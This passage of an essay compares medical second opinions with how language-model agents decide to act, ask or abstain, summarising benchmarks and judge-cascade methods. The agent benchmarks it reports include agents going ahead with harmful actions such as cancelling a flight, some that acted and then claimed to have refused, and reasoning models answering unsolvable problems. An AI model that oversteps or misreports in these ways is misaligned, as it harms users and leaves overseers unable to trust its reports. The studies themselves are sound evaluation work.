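or zero once this becomes negative. A correlation of 0.3 halves the value to 0.14, and a correlation above 0.59 removes it.

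The hospital can also wait for the first opinion before deciding whether to ask for a second. If the first doctor says "yes", a "no" from the second only lowers the chance of success back to 60%, and the patient still has the operation. The hospital therefore needs the second opinion only after a "no", which happens 48% of the time. Suppose each opinion costs 0.15. Asking both doctors every time costs 0.30, slightly more than the opinions are worth. Asking the second only after a "no" costs 0.22 on average, which leaves a small gain. An assistant that valued opinions one at a time would miss this gain because it would see no reason to ask the first doctor.

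Asking more doctors helps only up to a point if they all depend on the same evidence. Suppose the scan points to the right answer for 65% of patients and each doctor reads it correctly 77% of the time. Each doctor is then right 58% of the time, as before. The hospital could become certain of what the scan shows by asking enough doctors, but that would be worth only 10 × 0.65 − 6 = 0.5. If the doctors' errors were fully independent, enough opinions would be worth almost 4, the value of knowing the outcome. A single blood test that is right 80% of the time would be worth 2, so when a scan is ambiguous, it is better to get the blood test than to ask a hundred more doctors to read the scan.

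### Errors that doctors share

Real doctors' errors are not independent. If every reading in the biopsy study had a 24.7% chance of error, regardless of the slide and the other readers, two or more of three readers would be wrong about 15.3% of the time, so the simulated error rate would be at most 15.3%. It was 18.1%, because readers tended to misread the same difficult slides.

Doctors also influence each other. In a randomised trial led by Joann Elmore, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), 149 specialists in skin biopsies each read 18 cases, then read the same cases again at least a year later. On the second reading, the researchers showed them another specialist's diagnosis for a random selection of cases, and it was always either more or less severe than their own first diagnosis. Compared with seeing no diagnosis, seeing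 a more severe one made them 1.52 times as likely to make their own more severe, and seeing a milder one made them 1.38 times as likely to make their own milder. The pattern was similar among specialists who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. Some specialists changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

This influence doesn't necessarily make second opinions less accurate on average. *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions* reports an accuracy of 65.3% for single readers, 69.2% with a second reader who did not know the first diagnosis, and 69.9% with one who did. But readers who knew the first diagnosis agreed with it more often, and agreement tended to make them more confident even when the diagnosis was wrong. A learner that estimates overseer ignorance from disagreement would therefore underestimate that ignorance. The paper suggests a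 sensible compromise in which the second pathologist reads the slide without knowing the first diagnosis, and the two discuss the case if they differ.

Doctors may also hide disagreement out of courtesy. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* describes interviews with 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists. When they gave second opinions, they avoided reporting minor differences, to protect their relationship with the referring doctor.

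Doctors who learn from the same AI system may come to share its mistakes. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. Novices who trained with AI assistance became more accurate, whether or not they had AI help afterwards. However, they shared more errors than novices who had assistance only while diagnosing, which limited the benefit of pooling their judgements. In the second experiment, novices who had AI help with earlier diagnoses did better when they later worked unaided, and they shared fewer errors. So AI assistance doesn't always lead people to make the same mistakes, but an overseer who has learned from an AI system may be a less independent check on it.

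A hospital could look for a second doctor whose errors differ from the first one's. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2022) describes a system that predicts what another expert would say, given the first expert's answer. The system learns how each expert tends to answer, then uses a smaller set of cases that several experts answered to group those who respond alike. A hospital could use it to skip the second opinion when the doctors would probably agree, or to send the case to the doctor most likely to disagree. In a test with 20,426 judgements of 1,560 photographs, the system predicted further opinions more accurately than a comparable model without its causal structure. But the doctor most likely to disagree isn't always the one who knows more, since a doctor who guessed at random would also disagree often.

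### Panels of doctors and AI models

An AI model can be a useful second reader if it makes different mistakes from doctors. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) simulated panels that diagnosed more than 2,100 written case descriptions in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that panels combining doctors and AI models were significantly more accurate than panels of only one or the other. According to analytik.news, adding even one AI model to a group of doctors substantially improved the result.

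The advantage was clearest for open questions with many possible diagnoses, and less clear for yes-or-no decisions. One likely reason is that two judges who are both wrong about an open question will seldom pick the same wrong answer, so their agreement is strong evidence that they are right. Agreement is weaker evidence on a decision such as whether to operate, because there is only one wrong answer and two mistaken judges will always both choose it.

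*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* is one of the few papers to count the cases in which neither the doctors nor the AI knew the diagnosis. Intermediate and senior doctors and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to diagnose 40 cases, and the doctors then tried again with the model's help. A group of doctors was counted as correct on a case if more than half of its members diagnosed it correctly.

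| Who was right | Cases before doctors used the model | Cases afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups of doctors and the model | 16 | 27 |
| Senior doctors and the model | 7 | 5 |
| Only the model | 13 | 4 |
| Only senior doctors | 0 | 1 |
| Nobody | 4 | 3 |

The model's help resolved most of the cases that only the model could diagnose, but it made little difference to the four that nobody could diagnose at first. Senior doctors got one of those four right on the second attempt, although the model was wrong about it. Newer models may well leave fewer such cases, but these will then make up a larger share of the cases that remain unsolved.

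A better opinion helps only if doctors use it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access.

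### When the experts do not know either

If nobody available knows the answer, doctors have to look for new evidence. The most direct way is another test. Another option is watchful waiting, where they monitor the patient and treat only if the condition changes. This keeps their options open as long as the change becomes visible before it is too late to act. For example, women with atypia may have extra surveillance, so nobody has to decide at once whether the abnormal cells will become cancer.

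A trial treatment is also a test. Before an operation to stiffen a painful joint, the patient might wear a removable brace for two weeks. If the pain goes away while the brace holds the joint still, the operation is more likely to help. This works only if the patient can stop the treatment and its effect appears soon. Even then, one good response is fairly weak evidence, since many patients would have improved anyway.

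Randomised trials deal with ignorance that no individual patient's case can resolve. Chance decides who gets which treatment, so a large enough difference between the groups is probably due to the treatment. Suppose that the operation succeeds for either 80% or 40% of patients, and that both rates are equally likely. On present knowledge the chance of success is 60%, so operating on everyone is worth 2 per patient. If doctors knew the rate, they would operate only if it was 80%, when the operation is worth 6. Knowing the rate is therefore worth

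0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 = 1

for every later patient. A trial with 100 patients withholds the operation from 50 of them, for an expected loss of 50 × 2 = 100. If the trial settles the question, it makes up for this loss after 100 later patients.

Most of the benefit goes to people outside the trial. Even if the success rate turns out to be 80%, the next patient still has a 20% chance of lasting harm, because the trial shows how often the operation works but not which patients it will work for.

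### Clinical equipoise

A doctor who enters a patient in such a trial might seem to be failing that patient. If she believes the operation is worth 2, she expects participants to get only 1 on average, since half of them don't have the operation.

The philosopher Benjamin Freedman answered this objection in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987) by distinguishing two kinds of balance. Theoretical equipoise means that the evidence for two treatments is exactly even, so a small new finding or a hunch can end it. Clinical equipoise means that medical experts disagree about which treatment is better, and it can last even if every doctor has a firm preference. Freedman argued that a doctor with a preference may still offer the trial, provided she recognises that competent colleagues favour the other treatment.

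In the example, colleagues who believe the success rate is 40% value the operation at −2. In their view, entering the trial improves a patient's prospects from −2 to −1 if the patient would otherwise have had the operation. While the experts disagree, the trial withholds no agreed treatment.

Clinical equipoise means that the medical profession is divided on a question, whatever any one doctor believes. A doctor who is unsure about something on which the profession has good evidence should look it up or refer the patient. But if the profession is divided, she should tell the patient so even when she is sure of her own view, because her confidence doesn't settle the question. A learner with one overseer can't tell that overseer's doubt from the profession's, so it needs independent answers from several experts to detect clinical equipoise.

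Even a second opinion would miss a mistake that the whole profession shares. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which seemed an obvious way to prevent sudden death. A randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, then found that two of these drugs increased deaths. Before the trial, a second opinion would probably have supported the prescription.

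### Diagnoses and values

Researchers found that mistake because they could count deaths. Later events can confirm or refute many medical judgements, so hospitals can find out which doctors, tests and models to trust, as Alur and colleagues did with emergency patients. The comparison between medicine and value learning is weakest here, because later events may never show what a person's values were.

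Elmore and colleagues checked biopsy diagnoses against expert consensus. They explain that they could not use the later course of the disease, because removing the tissue, treating the patient and watching her more closely all change it. Much of the evidence on second opinions in medicine therefore measures agreement with better-regarded opinions, and many studies of value learning can measure no more than that.

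When the question is about values, the decision may also change the person who later judges it. A patient may say she is glad she had the operation, but if she had refused it, she might have adapted to her condition and been just as glad. Her later opinion is evidence, but it can't confirm the choice the way a healed bone can confirm a diagnosis.

Another surgeon may know more about the patient's spine but not about how she weighs pain against mobility. The surgeons who confirmed 53% of the diagnoses but only 34% of the recommendations for surgery may have disagreed with the original surgeons partly over how much risk is acceptable. Pooling their recommendations would average the surgeons' attitudes to risk, but the patient's attitude is the one that should count. Adjudication has the same limitation. Discussion can reveal that one doctor overlooked a mark on a scan, but when two people disagree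 about what matters, one of them may simply give way.

Medical practice is still a good model for the factual part of a decision about values. Former patients can describe life after the operation, and blind readings can show whether experts really agree about the risks. The design of the skin-biopsy trial also suggests a way to check the patient's answers. An assistant could ask her about the trade-off twice, some weeks apart, without reminding her of her first answer. If her answers differ, she is probably still unsure or has changed her mind. If they match, her preference is more likely to be settled, although she could still be wrong about how she will feel after the operation.

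## What language-model agents do when unsure

A language-model agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. A hospital can set a policy on which biopsies need a second reader, but an agent often has no similar policy on which actions to check with a person. Whenever it cancels a booking or sends a payment, it is also choosing not to check first.

### Acting or handing over

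DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, treat this choice as a trade-off between two costs. Handing a case over takes up a person's time. Acting on a wrong prediction costs more than that, while acting on a right one costs nothing. If p is the agent's chance of being right, it should hand over when

p < 1 − (cost of the person's time / cost of an error).

If an error is four times as bad as taking up the person's time, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. This is Chow's rule, with the person's time as the penalty for abstaining.

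The researchers tested eight models from four families on records of hotel bookings, loan applications, Wikipedia comments and film ratings. The agent had to predict, for example, whether a guest would cancel. It was also given a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then chose whether to act on its prediction or hand the case to a person. From these choices, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half of its cases. The prompts did not specify the harm of an error or the value of the person's time, so these implicit thresholds are the models' defaults. The last column of the table shows how harmful an error would have to be, relative to the value of the person's time, for each threshold to be right.

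| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means that, by the researchers' estimate, the model would hand over more than half of its cases even if the hint were always right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious. The larger Qwen model's threshold is 25 points higher than the smaller one's, but GPT-5-mini's is 38 points lower than the smaller GPT-5-nano's. An engineer who switches to a bigger model from the same family may get a much more or less cautious agent without changing any instructions.

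The researchers also removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its choices. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but in some conditions it was 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments.

Telling a model the penalties for errors and for handing over helped most when the model also reasoned at length before choosing. The next table shows how often two models chose the option with the lower penalty when an error was penalized four times as heavily as handing over.

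| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked better still. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B worked examples that showed how to take its accuracy from the hint and calculate the expected loss from acting. It then made the choice with the lower expected loss at least 98% of the time on every dataset, including the film ratings, which it had not trained on. Without the hint, it chose correctly only about 84% of the time, and only 48% to 68% of the time when the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for handing over. Its arithmetic was still correct, but it had not learned to estimate its own accuracy and made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

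The threshold also assumes that the person who takes over is never wrong. That is doubtful even for hotel bookings, since a manager often can't tell whether a guest will cancel. If the person is right with probability h, the agent should, as under the three-way rule, hand over only when

p < h − (cost of the person's time / cost of an error).

With the same four-to-one costs, the threshold drops from 75% to 65% if the person is right 90% of the time, and below 50% if the person is right less than 75% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, an agent with sound probabilities can be right at least half of the time by picking the likelier answer, so it should never hand over to someone in the second group. An agent trained on the original formula would still hand over to them.

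Six of the models also faced moral dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to hit one of two groups. They handed over 68% to 100% of these cases, with or without a hint. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju regard this as appropriate because such dilemmas have no objectively correct answer. But the models may simply tend not to decide moral questions, and the test does not show whether a person would find the dilemmas easier.

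### Separating an unclear request from a hard task

An agent doesn't need to hand over a whole task if one missing detail would resolve its uncertainty. But a single confidence score doesn't show whether the agent is unsure because the task is hard or because the user left something out. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore has the agent report two scores at each step.

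Before choosing an action, the agent rates how incomplete the request is. A score of 0 means the request has only one correct reading, 0.5 means it leaves open a detail on which the user probably has a preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent then picks an action and rates its confidence that the action will advance the task. If the request scores 0.5 or more, the agent must ask the user instead of acting. The method is implemented entirely in the prompt, so it requires no training or access to the model's internals.

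Matsnev tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2, on a simulated shopping site and on household tasks described in text. Half the requests lacked a detail, such as the colour of a shirt or where to put a mug. The main measure, F1, combines the share of the agent's questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete requests that it asked about. Using two scores instead of a single confidence score raised F1 by about 0.28 on average.

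The absolute results are less impressive. An agent that asked about every request would have an F1 of 0.67, because half of its questions would be necessary and it would miss no incomplete request. The two-score method averaged 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 in the shop. It decided correctly whether to ask 68% of the time in the household and 49% of the time in the shop, which is about chance. GPT-5.1 asked about only 10.5% of the incomplete shopping requests. Using two scores also seems to have lowered average task success slightly, from 28.6% with a single score to 27.0%.

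When the agent asked about an incomplete request, the simulated user always replied with the full request. The test therefore covers users who have not said what they want, but not users who don't know. A real shopper may not have thought about the colour, or may not know which size fits. Asking "Which size?" won't help a shopper who doesn't know their size, but asking for measurements might. To choose between those questions, an agent would need a third score for how likely the user is to know the answer.

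*EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the online-shop company Shopify that already acts on different reasons for doubt. A coordinating model passes merchants' questions to smaller specialised models. The researchers trained these specialists to return one of four reasons when they cannot help: the question is ambiguous, information is missing, the function does not exist, or the question belongs with another specialist. The coordinator can then ask the merchant, redirect the question or use a fallback. The share of correct responses, which includes justified refusals, rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. The system would still need a fifth category for cases where the merchant cannot supply the missing information.

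### Holding back when the answer is unavailable

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that they should not have answered outright. In one example, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. The researchers counted any response that avoided a definite answer as abstention, including a question or a statement of doubt.

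The models' scores ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. In general, the models did better on questions that nobody can answer than on questions that lacked a detail, although a missing detail is easier to fix. Perhaps this is because questions without a known answer are easier to recognise by their subject.

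*AbstentionBench* compared two models trained to reason step by step with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. The reasoning models often invented missing details. When one of them was given a longer reasoning budget, its answers became more accurate, but abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. *AbstentionBench* suggests that the cause is training that rewards correct answers to problems that always have one. In a family of models with published training stages, that kind of training reduced abstention. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

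*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but do not report this in their answers. Better detection of ignorance may not be enough, because a model can detect that a problem is unsolvable and still give an answer.

An agent with tools can also do damage before it notices that it should have stopped. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and hold back from the other, and the two differ by a single change to the request, the tools or the data. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

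The 17 models scored between 33.0% and 59.5%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 nearly tied for the highest score. On average, models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete but only 59.1% of those they should not. Only Opus 4.7 was better at holding back than at acting. From one generation to the next, Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing tasks and worse at holding back.

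Agents did best when they lacked a necessary tool (67% of pairs) and worst when their sources contradicted each other (28%), for example when a file was dated 2024 and the official registry listed 2025. They were no more careful with tasks that would change something, such as sending a payment, than with tasks that only required a report.

On tasks that called for holding back, agents did so properly in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8%, they took no harmful action but failed to tell the user about the problem, and in 19.7% they went ahead. In the remaining 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed to have refused. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When the problem came to light only during the task, agents had already seen it and continued anyway in 74% of the failures.

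Both benchmarks accept a question or a refusal as abstention, so they measure whether a model holds back, not whether it picks the right alternative. The agent should ask the dog owner, who can look up the weight, but the user with the contradictory dates may not know which one is right, and then the agent should look for a third source instead of asking.

### Judges that pass on hard comparisons

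Engineers also use language models as judges that compare two answers in place of human annotators. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) arranges these judges in a cascade. A cheap model judges first and passes the comparison to a stronger model if its confidence is too low. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system abstains, and people can decide.

Lail found that a judge's stated confidence was unreliable for real sentence pairs as well as for dice. Jung and colleagues instead prompt the judge several times, each time with a few examples of annotators' past choices, and average its predictions. Confidence is low when these simulated annotators disagree. For GPT-4, this halved the calibration error compared with the usual methods.

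The system then needs a confidence threshold for each judge. Engineers start with a very strict threshold and test it on a few hundred comparisons that people have labelled. They relax it step by step for as long as they can be 90% sure that the judge disagrees with people no more often than the user allows. Suppose the user allows a 10% disagreement rate, and a judge is confident enough to decide 300 of the labelled comparisons. If it disagrees with people on 20 of them, the true rate is probably below 9%, so the threshold passes. If it disagrees on 25, the measured rate is 8.3%, but the true rate could plausibly be 10.8%, so the threshold fails.

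GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every comparison of chatbot answers. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade judged 63.2% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of those judgements, and cheaper models made the rest. The guarantee depends on new comparisons resembling the labelled ones, but the cascade still met the target at least 90% of the time when the new answers came from different chatbots.

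Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, accept more judgements in return for a weaker guarantee. They show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and average the results, so that a judge that favours whichever answer comes first ends up near 50% and abstains. If the user allows an error rate α and the judge decides n labelled comparisons, a threshold passes when

number of errors ≤ α × n − 1.

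With α at 10% and 300 comparisons, this allows up to 29 errors, so the judge with 25 errors would pass. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of labelled comparisons, whereas Jung and colleagues' guarantee holds for at least 90% of such sets. In tests with a 10% limit, the actual error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%.

When there are more than two answers, an LLM judge can also narrow them to a shortlist instead of picking one. The method in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) produces a shortlist that very probably contains the answer people prefer. It picks a single answer only if it can certify that choice, and otherwise abstains or escalates.

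### What the guarantee is worth when people are guessing

These methods guarantee agreement with human labels, which is useful only if the labels reflect knowledge. When people choose at random on a comparison, any judge will match their label half the time. If 30% of the comparisons a judge decides are toss-ups of this kind, and it matches people on all the others, it can still reach 85% agreement (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85). The user then gets confident verdicts on the 30% that people could not answer.

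A good confidence score should filter out many of these cases, and some evidence suggests that it does. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each chatbot comparison. On average, 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority when the system gave a verdict, compared with 81.5% when it abstained. In groups this small, 69% to 75% of annotators would side with the majority on average even if they all guessed. People therefore seem to know something about many of the comparisons on which the system abstains, so those are worth passing on to them.

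Simulated annotators can disagree either because the judge cannot predict people's choices or because people themselves are divided. The cascade abstains in both cases, but a few more human labels will resolve the doubt only in the first.

The way researchers prepare human labels can also hide the problem. Badshah and colleagues removed ties from their data, so their guarantee does not cover comparisons that people rated as equal. Others combine several ratings into one label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) warns that this can mislead when more than one rating is reasonable, and *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that combining ratings often makes judges appear to match or surpass people. Such cases are common. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators agreed on only about a quarter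 of the items, and judges did worse where the annotators disagreed more.

*BayesJudge* (2026) keeps more of this information by estimating each rater's error pattern separately and allowing a third verdict besides A and B. But like a tie, that verdict can mean either that the rater has no preference or that the rater doesn't know which is better.

No threshold helps when people share a mistake. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, a judge that perfectly predicted the misled shoppers' ratings would have met any guarantee of agreement with them while approving false claims.

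### What developers' rules say

Developers also give their models written rules about doubt. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) distinguishes misunderstanding a task from carrying it out badly. To avoid misunderstandings, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask when appropriate. To limit the harm from mistakes in execution, such as a wrong medication dose, it should take steps such as controlling side effects and expressing uncertainty.

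The instruction to ask is useful when the user has not said what they want, and the instruction to express uncertainty is useful when the assistant is unsure of its facts. Neither covers the case where the user doesn't know what they want. If a patient asks for help arranging the irreversible operation but hasn't decided whether to have it, the assistant could follow both instructions by asking what she wants and mentioning the 40% chance of lasting harm, and she might still be unable to answer. Under a rule for this case, the assistant could first ask whether she has decided and, if she hasn't, suggest ways to find out more.

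The existing rules are also fairly weak. According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version of the spec made asking clarifying questions and expressing uncertainty guidelines, which are defaults that other instructions can override. A company that wants fewer interruptions could tell its assistant to ask less often. That may be reasonable when the assistant is buying a shirt, but before an irreversible step it would remove the user's chance to say "I don't know".
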